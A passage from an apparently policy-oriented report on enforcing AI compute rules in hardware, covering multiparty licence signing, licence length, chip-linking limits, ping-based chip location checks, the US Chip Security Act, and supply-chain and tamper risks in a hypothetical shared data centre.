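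Ansari recommends counters for domestic regulation, where the operator is likely to cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. That seems right for H. Counters might stop a tenant from exceeding its quota by mistake, but A has little reason to rely on them if it suspects B of trying to cheat with the operator's help.

### Dividing the power to sign

If S held the only signing key, it could shut down the whole data centre by refusing to sign licences, which would give it considerable political leverage. Joint approval divides that power among n parties. The chip stores their public keys and accepts a licence only if at least k of them have signed it.

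Petrie and Aarne publish a short program that requires joint approval for updates to a chip's rules. It hashes the update, compares each signature with a list of authorised signers, ignores repeat signatures from the same signer and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. The same program would work for licences.

If the chip needs signatures from k of n parties to keep running, any n − k + 1 of them can stop it by withholding their signatures, because fewer than k parties are then left to sign. With three signatories, A, B and H, there are three possible rules, since k can be 1, 2 or 3.

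| Signatures required | Who can authorise the chips | Who can stop them | Can one state authorise alone? | Can one state veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | A, B or H | Only all three together | Yes | No |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two | No | No |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | A, B or H | No | Yes |

The number needed to start the chips and the number needed to stop them always add up to n + 1, which is four here, so making a licence easier to obtain also makes it harder to withhold.

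The 1-of-3 rule protects A's service because A can sign for its own machines without B's or H's agreement. But B can do the same, so the licence can't stop B from training a forbidden model. Under the 3-of-3 rule, A can stop B, but B or H can also stop A, and a lost key or a dispute between states can halt every machine. The 2-of-3 rule still works if one signatory is lost, but B and H could keep licensing B's 5,000 accelerators while refusing to license A's. A could reduce that risk by insisting that one licence cover all 10,000 machines, but then it could no longer stop B's machines without also stopping its own.

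Joint approval can keep A and B from running machines that H wants to stop, but no choice of k can force H to keep the machines running, because H can always order the operator to cut the power. The chip maker also has more control than the table shows. If the signature check is in ordinary firmware, the company in S that signs the firmware could issue a version without it.

States may want to require fewer signatures for keeping the chips running than for changing the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that every major state or bloc sign any new rule, so that a majority cannot impose rules aimed at one member. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that operators have to install the latest one. If the states could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one. Otherwise a single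 state could demand concessions by threatening to let every chip lock. This threat would be especially dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips.

But extensions must not be too easy. If one signature were enough, B could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old version for its own chips. Attestation of the installed version would reveal this on any machine A could check. Each state's signing key could also be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the state could not approve two conflicting versions without leaving a trace. The report leaves the details of that device to future research.

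Ansari classifies joint control of training runs as speculative and found no prototype. Counting signatures is easy, but states would still have to decide who signs, how each signatory protects its key and what happens if one doesn't respond.

### How long a licence should last

Short licences allow fast enforcement. Suppose A and H decide to stop B under the 2-of-3 rule just after B's chips have received a 90-day licence. At half their maximum speed, B's 5,000 accelerators could still perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations before the licence expired, nearly twice the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The total would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁴ with a seven-day licence and 2.2 × 10²³ with a one-day licence.

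Long licences protect honest tenants against broken cables, cyberattacks and slow officials. If A received a fresh seven-day licence every day, it could lose contact for up to six days without interrupting its work. With a one-day licence, a weekend outage could wipe out a month's training run unless A's software had saved the results. But long licences also delay the shutdown when the signatories refuse to renew. A chip that receives no licence cannot distinguish a refusal from a failed connection, so it keeps working for the same length of time in either case.

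Short licences are safer when renewals arrive reliably. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that chips can check licences entirely offline and that people can deliver renewals by hand. Petrie's plan for the security blocks uses licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. For sensitive machines that operators keep off the internet, Petrie and Aarne suggest sending licences through a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, so nothing can leak out. This suits licences with serial numbers, but chips that use nonces must first send one out.

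For the data centre in H, a licence lasting about a week seems a reasonable compromise. B could do well under 10²⁵ operations after a refusal, and engineers would have several days to repair a connection. Slowing the hardware gradually at the end of the licence would further reduce the disruption from a missed renewal.

### Limits on linking chips

Another kind of limit restricts how many chips can work together. Large training runs divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If chips could communicate quickly only in small groups, they could still run most finished models but would be much less useful for training the largest ones.

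According to Ansari, one proposal arose from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Under the proposal, chips would communicate at full speed within an approved group and at less than 1 gigabyte a second outside it. NVLink on an H100 carries up to 900 gigabytes a second. If two groups had to exchange a 200-gigabyte update after every training step, each exchange would take about 0.2 seconds at NVLink's speed and 200 seconds over a single link running at 1 gigabyte a second. Over 100,000 steps, the slower link would add 231 days.

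Petrie and Aarne explain how guarantee processors could use encryption to enforce membership of a group of chips. Before a job starts, each processor requests the public keys of the chips it will send data to from an approval service. If the limit is 1,000 chips, the service supplies keys for no more than that number. The processor then creates a key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to the approved chips. Any other chip on the network that received the data could not read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own.

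Newer training methods make limits on communication speed between groups less effective. With DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that this has cut communication by a factor of up to 500 in experiments with models of up to 10 billion parameters. A 500-fold cut would shrink the 231 days of waiting to about 11 hours. *DiLoCoX* (2025) extends the approach to models with over 100 billion parameters, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that such methods become more effective as models grow.

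Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that limits on the size of computing clusters do not by themselves prevent large training runs. Regulators could slow the links further, but that would also hurt scientists who run weather models or other large simulations. Ansari found no quantitative study of a link speed that would stop the largest training runs but still allow such work. In H, where both tenants' machines are in one known building, a limit on linking could support a quota of operations, which counts the work however the tenants divide it, but would be a poor substitute for that quota.

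### What exists in late 2026

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists limits on chip-to-chip networking, remote enforcement and multiparty control as possible ways to enforce rules on AI. More than two years later, all three are still mostly proposals. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues cited surveys that reached the same conclusion. Many of the parts exist, but published work does not describe a complete system that states could install in H.

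| Component | Stage of development |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and performance counters | In H100s already |
| Licences that unlock processor features | On sale from Intel, for commercial purposes |
| Operating licences in accelerator firmware | Published design |
| Security blocks across the chip | Published circuit design, with no working prototype |
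| Guarantee processor and enclosure | A partial prototype that measures power, but no complete system |
| Gradual slowing of a chip | Computer simulation |
| Joint approval by several states | Proposal, with a short sample program |
| On-chip limits on linking | Proposal |

Firmware would be the quickest route. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment about a year. These were rough guesses made without access to the chips' internal designs. The manufacturer would have to help, because the chips accept only firmware it has signed.

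New hardware takes much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. After the new chips went on sale, it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for training the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between about September 2030 and November 2034. It could take longer if the world's stock of chips grew more slowly, because old chips would remain important for more of that time. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread.

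Petrie and Aarne estimate that, if the parts prove easy to integrate, a separate team might fit guarantee processors to existing servers in two to four years, with research and development costing $10 million to $100 million. They originally wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of data-centre construction, but that date now looks out of reach.

If A and B agreed to fill the data centre in H only with controlled accelerators, they could start as soon as those went on sale, without waiting for the whole world to replace its chips. The licences would bind both tenants inside the building, but B could still train a forbidden model on older chips somewhere else.

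## Checking where the chips are

The limits on the data centre in H apply only to chips that stay in H. If the operator sold 500 of the accelerators abroad and reported them as broken, S would no longer know who had them, and A might keep counting them in B's idle capacity. A location check is closer to use at scale than any other control proposed for AI chips. It needs no new hardware, Nvidia already runs a version of it, and the US Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on exported chips.

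### Smuggling and export controls

Demand for these checks comes mainly from US export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rules using trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers abroad. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains why enforcement is difficult. Factories outside the United States make the chips, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user, with an opportunity for smuggling at each sale.

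*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace three likely routes for chips into China: university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia and a large chip importer. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia often imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on. Some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs, as many as the whole data centre in H.

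Nobody knows how many advanced chips have been smuggled into China. Tavenner cites one estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, enough for 45 data centres like the one in H. Such estimates start with the chips in known smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. US indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten of these schemes. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models that add an allowance for undetected smuggling.

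The result depends heavily on that allowance. Suppose the known schemes involved 50,000 chips. If half of all smuggling had escaped detection, the total would be 100,000, but if 90% had, it would be 500,000. The figure of 450,000 is therefore only a rough guide to the scale of smuggling.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed it was happening, as Caro (2026) recounts in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*.

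### Measuring distance with a timer

The leading technical proposal uses the same signing key as attestation. The verifier sets up a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back, and the server stops the timer and checks the signature. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

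maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 kilometres a second, in case the operator had a radio link.

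| Round-trip time | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in air |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ms | 20 km | 30 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

In practice the limit is looser, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. If the signal travels for one millisecond and the chip takes five to sign, the server measures six milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 600 kilometres by fibre. The verifier can subtract the signing time only if it is sure that the chip could not have signed any faster.

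That is still precise enough for many export rules. Suppose the nearest country to which S forbids exports begins 1,500 kilometres from a landmark server in H. Any valid reply in less than 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in that country, whatever kind of link the operator uses. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, favours this method over satellite positioning because it is precise enough. GPS is far more precise, but it is easier to fake, and its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

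### What the operator can fake

An operator can easily make a chip look farther away than it is by holding back the reply or sending it through a longer cable. A 20-millisecond delay might make a chip in H appear to be up to 3,000 kilometres away, but this would only lead to an inspection. The operator cannot make a distant chip look near. If a chip were 3,000 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 20 milliseconds by any route, and the operator could not prepare an answer in advance because it would not know the nonce.

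This protection depends on treating each time as an upper limit on the chip's distance. If the verifier instead treated the delays to three servers as exact distances and calculated where the three circles crossed, the operator could hold back some replies longer than others and shift the calculated position, perhaps into a permitted country. When the verifier uses the times only as upper limits, extra delay makes a circle larger, and the chip must still be inside all three.

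The limit applies to whichever machine signed the reply. If smugglers copied the key out of a chip, they could leave a cheap computer in H to answer the server on time while the chip worked in another country. Forwarding each nonce to the real chip would not help them, because the extra distance would delay the reply. The check's reliability therefore depends on how well the chip's key is protected.

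A smuggler can more simply prevent a chip from replying at all. A chip cannot reply while it is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, so the verifier cannot tell at first whether a chip that doesn't reply is stolen or broken. If 1% of the accelerators in H are out of service on a given day, 100 chips will fail to reply for legitimate reasons. The verifier needs a register of every chip that should reply, which IAPS also recommends, and someone who can go and look for those that don't.

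### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026 Feldgoise and CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a study of five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They divide geolocation into satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies, which they call ping-based location verification.

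They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings. That is a strong result for pings, although the simulations only cover conditions their designers thought of. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings still have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them to help mainly by giving investigators leads and forcing smugglers to spend money evading them.

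CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. An inspector can read the serial number of a chip that is switched off, and could notice that a cheap computer is answering in place of a missing one. Pings can reach thousands of chips every day and show the inspector where to go. In H, even a random visit would help. As with job records, sampling works, so an inspector who looked for 300 chips chosen at random from the register would probably notice if 1% were missing.

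Pings look cheap because the work is mostly software. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If they checked a million chips, that would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year, which is trivial for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The cost could be lower, since a demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers. These estimates come from advocates of the method and leave out the cost of the staff needed to follow up suspicious results.

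### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to make such checks compulsory is the US Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to the government at about $12 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

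Supporters then worked to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed. The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The Act was not yet law as of that date.

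Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered a version for the defence bill in June, and negotiators may have changed details since. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and one year to bring them into force. Every covered AI chip that a company exported would then need a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to check whether somebody had illegally diverted it. The first version of the bill allowed only 180 days before this requirement took effect.

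Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The amendment lists periodic audits at the buyer's site and pings from trusted landmark servers among the options. A third option is a periodic attestation. Here that means a company's statement that it can account for all its chips and has kept them under its control, not a report signed by a chip. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the Act could lead to worldwide use of pings or require little more than paperwork and an annual visit at many data centres.

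Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than random inspections. An operator that knew the date could bring in borrowed chips, or move incriminating ones out, before the inspectors arrived. Rehman writes as a layperson, but the point is sound. Random sampling in H would also work only if the operator could not prepare.

The amendment calls for evidence of a chip's location. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware, but it does not forbid them outright. The lack of a ban may matter to Chinese officials who suspect US chips contain hidden functions. A smuggled chip would keep running at full speed after failing a location check. Turning these checks into a usage control would require something like Petrie's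 operating licences, with a new check before each renewal.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and could require designers, sellers and exporters to provide the information for it. If Commerce found that the rules overburdened American companies and met several other conditions, it could waive them after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

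### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony to the Senate committee, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, ten times as many as in H. Nvidia also promised to continue visiting customers' sites after delivery.

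Nvidia's tool infers a chip's location from communication delays and other data that the servers report, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not published enough detail to show whether the tool sets a strict maximum distance or only produces an estimate that an operator could manipulate. When Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, it told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, Newsroom America reports.

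The announcement shows that location checks can run on many real machines. It is weaker evidence that they catch smugglers, because the customers who install the tool are probably the more honest ones. A shell company that plans to relabel its chips and disappear will not keep the software running. Nvidia can presumably refuse to sell such a company more chips, but that would not recover the first shipment. Nvidia also chose its own rule and could change it, whereas under the Act a government would set the rules.

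### What location proves for shared compute

For the data centre in H, a location check would help S most. If all 10,000 chips reply quickly enough and nobody has copied their keys, S knows, without relying on the operator's word, that none of the chips is in a forbidden country.

A could use the same check for a data-residency rule, such as a law that allows hospitals to process medical records in H but nowhere else abroad. A would need both an attestation report and a timed reply, and would have to make sure that the same chip produced them. Otherwise the operator could prove that one chip is in H and process the records on another chip elsewhere. The location check covers only the chip, so A would still have to rely on the attested program not to send copies of the records elsewhere abroad.

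The method is also too coarse for small countries. Luxembourg, which hosts Estonia's data embassy, is only about 57 kilometres wide, so a circle with a radius of 100 kilometres around any point in it includes parts of neighbouring countries. To rule out those countries, a server in the middle of Luxembourg would need a reply in less than 0.2 milliseconds, not counting the time the chip takes to sign. A rule that kept data within the European Union would be far easier to check, at least for a data centre well inside the Union's borders.

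Location checks also help with compute accounting, which assumes that all of B's 5,000 accelerators are in the building. Pings could reveal that 100 of them were gone, but not that B had bought 100 extra chips elsewhere and brought them in, because no server would be set up to contact those chips.

Location checks don't show S or A who is using the chips, or for what. Critics and supporters of the Act agree on this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, says the same limit protects privacy, because a ping reveals nothing about a chip's models, data or computations. That would reassure A about its medical records, but B could train a forbidden model on chips that passed every location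 check.

The gap matters because a customer who cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act, arguing that export controls restricted the sale of chips but did not adequately cover remote access to them (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). The Commerce Department has since issued rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide. Nvidia has also told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026). A provider in Malaysia could keep all its chips where they are supposed to be and meet that condition while earning 49% of its revenue from Chinese customers.

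## Trusting the chip, its maker and whoever can touch it

A location check can't be trusted if smugglers have copied the chip's key, and neither can any other proof that relies on a chip's signature. All such proofs assume that the maker generated the keys honestly and guarded them well, that the design and the factory added nothing hidden, that the firmware is sound, and that nobody with physical access has extracted a key. In the example, somebody has the means and a reason to break each of these assumptions.

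### Who made the keys

The certificate chain that A checks ends at the designer's root key, and A cannot see what the designer did before issuing the first certificate. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of a TEE to accept. Anyone who has a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, could sign a valid report of any measurement without having the chip.

The designer in S has that power, and so might one of its employees, whom B could bribe. With a false key, B could report an approved program while running a forbidden one. S could impersonate a protected server in H and receive the decryption key for A's medical records. S could also fabricate a report of forbidden software on one of B's machines, and B would struggle to prove its innocence.

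A public list of keys would remove part of the danger. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacture of guarantee processors publish its own list of their public keys, so that outsiders can compare the lists. If A had such a list for the 10,000 accelerators in H, it could reject a report signed with the 10,001st key. But A could not use the list to detect whether the maker had kept copies of the genuine secret keys, because a signature made with a copy is just as valid as the chip's own.

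### What the factory may have added

The company in S designs the chips but probably has another company make them, most likely in Taiwan. Its design may include ready-made blocks licensed from other firms, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* warns that buyers can learn little about their security. A block supplier, the factory or the company that packages the chips could add a hidden circuit. The state where the factory is could then read A's data, exempt its friends from usage limits or disable the chips in a crisis, perhaps without S knowing.

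*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of hidden circuits mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture. Ansari considers such circuits a more serious threat from states than laboratory attacks on finished chips. A laboratory has to attack chips one at a time, while one change at the factory can affect a whole production run.

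Cankaya and colleagues list two changes to a chip that would be very hard to see: altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors, and swapping the piece of silicon inside the chip's package. No software update can repair either. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), the survey they rely on, found no single technique sufficient. Making the chips domestically would not solve the problem, because foreign governments can also recruit workers in those factories.

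### Firmware that only the maker can sign

An NVIDIA GPU runs only firmware NVIDIA has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. This prevents the operator in H from installing an altered version, but A has to trust the official one. Most of the code is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer much of its behaviour from the outside. NVIDIA could add a harmful function, or hackers working for B or H could find a flaw before NVIDIA does. Either could let an attacker obtain A's data or produce a false report.

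Tom's Hardware reported a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports on AMD server processors. Researchers at ETH Zurich had told AMD about it in August 2025. During the eight months before the disclosure, a customer who followed all the published advice could still have accepted a forged report. AMD issued patches, and a customer can now insist on a patched version.

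Firmware is still the easiest of the four problems to fix because the maker can correct it after delivery, unlike a hidden circuit or a stolen key that is fused into the chip.

### When the operator is the suspect

In 2025, academic teams with physical access to current server chips used cheap equipment to obtain attestation keys and produce false reports.

The makers say their products were never meant to prevent this. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), said it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), said the research did not change its statement that such attacks are out of scope. Gu and colleagues also place sophisticated physical attacks outside the threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs, and note that opening a modern GPU risks destroying it. But A's data are only as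 safe as the weaker of the GPU and the processor beside it.

Chip makers sometimes fix flaws that fall outside their stated threat models. AMD released fixes in December 2025 for another such flaw that required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But customers cannot count on such fixes, and Gloria Z points out that a company gains little commercially from making its products robust against extreme adversaries.

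The makers' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, who mainly want protection from a dishonest administrator or another tenant. The cloud company also has its own reasons to keep intruders away from its servers. In H, however, the party under suspicion may be the operator or the government that can give it orders. That party controls the doors, guards and cameras, and can work on a server for as long as it likes. The makers' exclusion therefore covers the party that A most needs to check.

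The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key protects. B would need keys for about 100 chips to hide 100 accelerators behind false reports, and each extraction would risk discovery. The operator might need to compromise only one of A's 625 servers to read A's medical records, since A sends the decryption key to every server that passes its checks. A could limit the loss by encrypting the records in separate batches and giving each server only the keys it needs. Relying on attestation alone for protection against H would still be unwise.

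### Open designs and dissected chips

One remedy is to publish the design of the root of trust, as the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects do. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Experts from A, B and H could all examine the same design for flaws and hidden functions, which is realistic because a root of trust is small. The rest of the accelerator's design would remain secret, though, and a hidden circuit there could still leak data.

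Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the design with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to spot, and the owner can arrange the same logic in different ways, so a factory would find it hard to plant a circuit that interfered with it.

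HiPEAC, a European computing network, considers complete, automated reverse engineering of chips crucial for formal guarantees about the whole supply chain. It recommends long-term research into how to do this without errors or damage to the chip.

Until such methods exist, thorough examination will often destroy the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. As with job records, a random sample of 300 would probably reveal that somebody had swapped 1% of the accelerators, but examining it would destroy 3% of the data centre's chips, worth $9 million at $30,000 each. A circuit added to the design would be in every chip, so inspectors would need to examine only a few, but they would have to recognise the circuit among billions of transistors. No sample would reveal that the maker had kept copies of the keys, because copying them does not change the chips.

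Ansari cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues that includes destructive testing only at its highest level of assurance. They considered that level not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* is more optimistic and describes a verifiable supply chain as within reach, because existing and ongoing research covers various parts of the problem. But A needs a supplier that has combined that work. Ilhan and colleagues propose a more modest approach, in which neutral organisations do the checking and apply the strictest checks to the chips where an attack would do the most harm. In H, that would mean starting with the small processors that hold keys and enforce limits.

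### Keys from physical variation

No two chips are exactly alike. When a chip powers up, for example, some memory cells tend to settle at 0 and others at 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns this kind of variation into a secret key. The factory does not have to create or record the key, and the chip does not have to store it while switched off.

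Gloria Z presents PUFs as a way to avoid having to trust the maker with keys. But somebody still has to certify that each public key came from a genuine chip, and if S's designer did this alone, it could still certify a false key. Officials from A, B and S could instead watch each chip produce its public key for the first time and jointly sign a list of the keys. They would also have to examine the circuit that reads the chip's physical variation, in case it passed the secret to someone else.

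A PUF does not make a key safe from a well-equipped laboratory either. Petrie and Aarne note that the key is exposed inside the chip during use. They suggest building the PUF into the wall of the protective enclosure, so that opening the enclosure would destroy the key. The chip could then no longer sign reports, but it might still compute unless it also needed the key to unlock its firmware. Even then, one leaked copy of the firmware might be enough to restart every chip.

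### Signatures from several makers

A server in H already produces reports from two makers' chips, since its processor comes from Intel or AMD and its GPUs come from NVIDIA. However, all three companies are American, and Gloria Z thinks treaty partners would probably not accept relying only on makers based in one country.

Petrie and Aarne propose putting three guarantee processors from different makers in the same device. All three would run the same instructions, and the device would act on the majority result. Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of corrupting each maker, and corrupting one does not make corrupting another more likely.

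| Rule | Chance that the adversary can approve a false result | Chance that it can block a true one |
|---|---|---|
| One maker decides | 5% | 5% |
| All three must agree | About 0.01% | 14% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring all three to agree protects best against forgery but makes sabotage easier, a risk that Petrie and Aarne mention. The majority rule reduces both risks about sevenfold. These figures overstate the protection if two of the makers are under S's law, use the same factory or license the same block of circuitry. A would therefore need makers that are independent in all these respects. They are probably easier to find for a small guarantee processor than for an accelerator, which only a few companies can make.

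The network gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose avoids the need for a jointly trusted chip, but only for checking what enters and leaves the building.

### Guarding the building together

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, protection against cheap physical attacks depends entirely on the data centre keeping unauthorised people out. The post treats relying on this as reasonable at large cloud companies. Intel (2025) advises customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and says owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. In H, these certificates would confirm that a server belongs to the operator, which would not reassure A if A distrusts the operator.

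The guards would therefore have to answer to more than one state. A could put its own people in charge of its 625 servers, much as Estonia controls entry to its rooms in Luxembourg. This would protect A's secrets from H, but if B did the same, neither tenant could check the other. Joint guards, with cameras and seals that both tenants could inspect, would work better here.

Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used for nuclear materials would be fairly simple to adapt. People have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

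Repairs would give someone who wanted to cheat their best opportunity. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 10,000 accelerators in H would have about five failures a day. Not every failure requires opening a server, but technicians would often have a legitimate reason to open one. Inspectors from both sides would have to watch the repairs, or the operator would have to leave broken machines sealed and install spares.

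Guarding also has to begin before the chips reach the building. An operator that had the servers for a month before the inspectors arrived could have extracted keys, and seals added later would not reveal it. For machines already in use, A would need new keys created under joint supervision or, failing that, new chips.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Researchers disagree about how much physical protection is enough. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls for open designs, a supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction, and tamper-proof enclosures that could resist even highly motivated states. If an enclosure detected an intrusion, it would erase the chip's secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

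Ansari argues for tamper evidence, the standard used in nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounts, seals, cameras and inspections to make it likely that a state's diversion of uranium will be discovered. These measures do not make diversion physically impossible. Similarly, a state that attacked its own chips should leave traces that inspectors could find. Ansari sets different aims for three classes of adversary.

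| Adversary | Likely methods | Aim of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding licence fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| A well-funded criminal group | Physical attacks on selected chips | The same, with stronger hardware |
| A state | Laboratory work on a few chips, interference in the supply chain | Make cheating likely to be discovered |

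Signed firmware and similar features on current chips do much to counter the first class. The second is harder to counter. Ansari, for instance, doubts that the 40,000 transistors Petrie allows for each security block leave enough room for defences against physical attack. An enclosure, by contrast, can concentrate its defences in one place.

Tamper-proofing that can withstand states is still a goal. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device. An enclosure for accelerators would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and attackers might get in through the openings for air or coolant.

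Ansari's standard is therefore the more realistic one for now, but evidence of tampering deters only a state that wants to avoid discovery. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. The agency knew at once what had happened and could not stop it. If H seized the data centre and disabled the licence checks, everyone would know from the broken seals, but H would have 10,000 working accelerators. At half their maximum speed, these could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

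By the same calculation, an operator could finish a run of that size between visits if inspectors checked the seals only once a month. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send a signal that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop.

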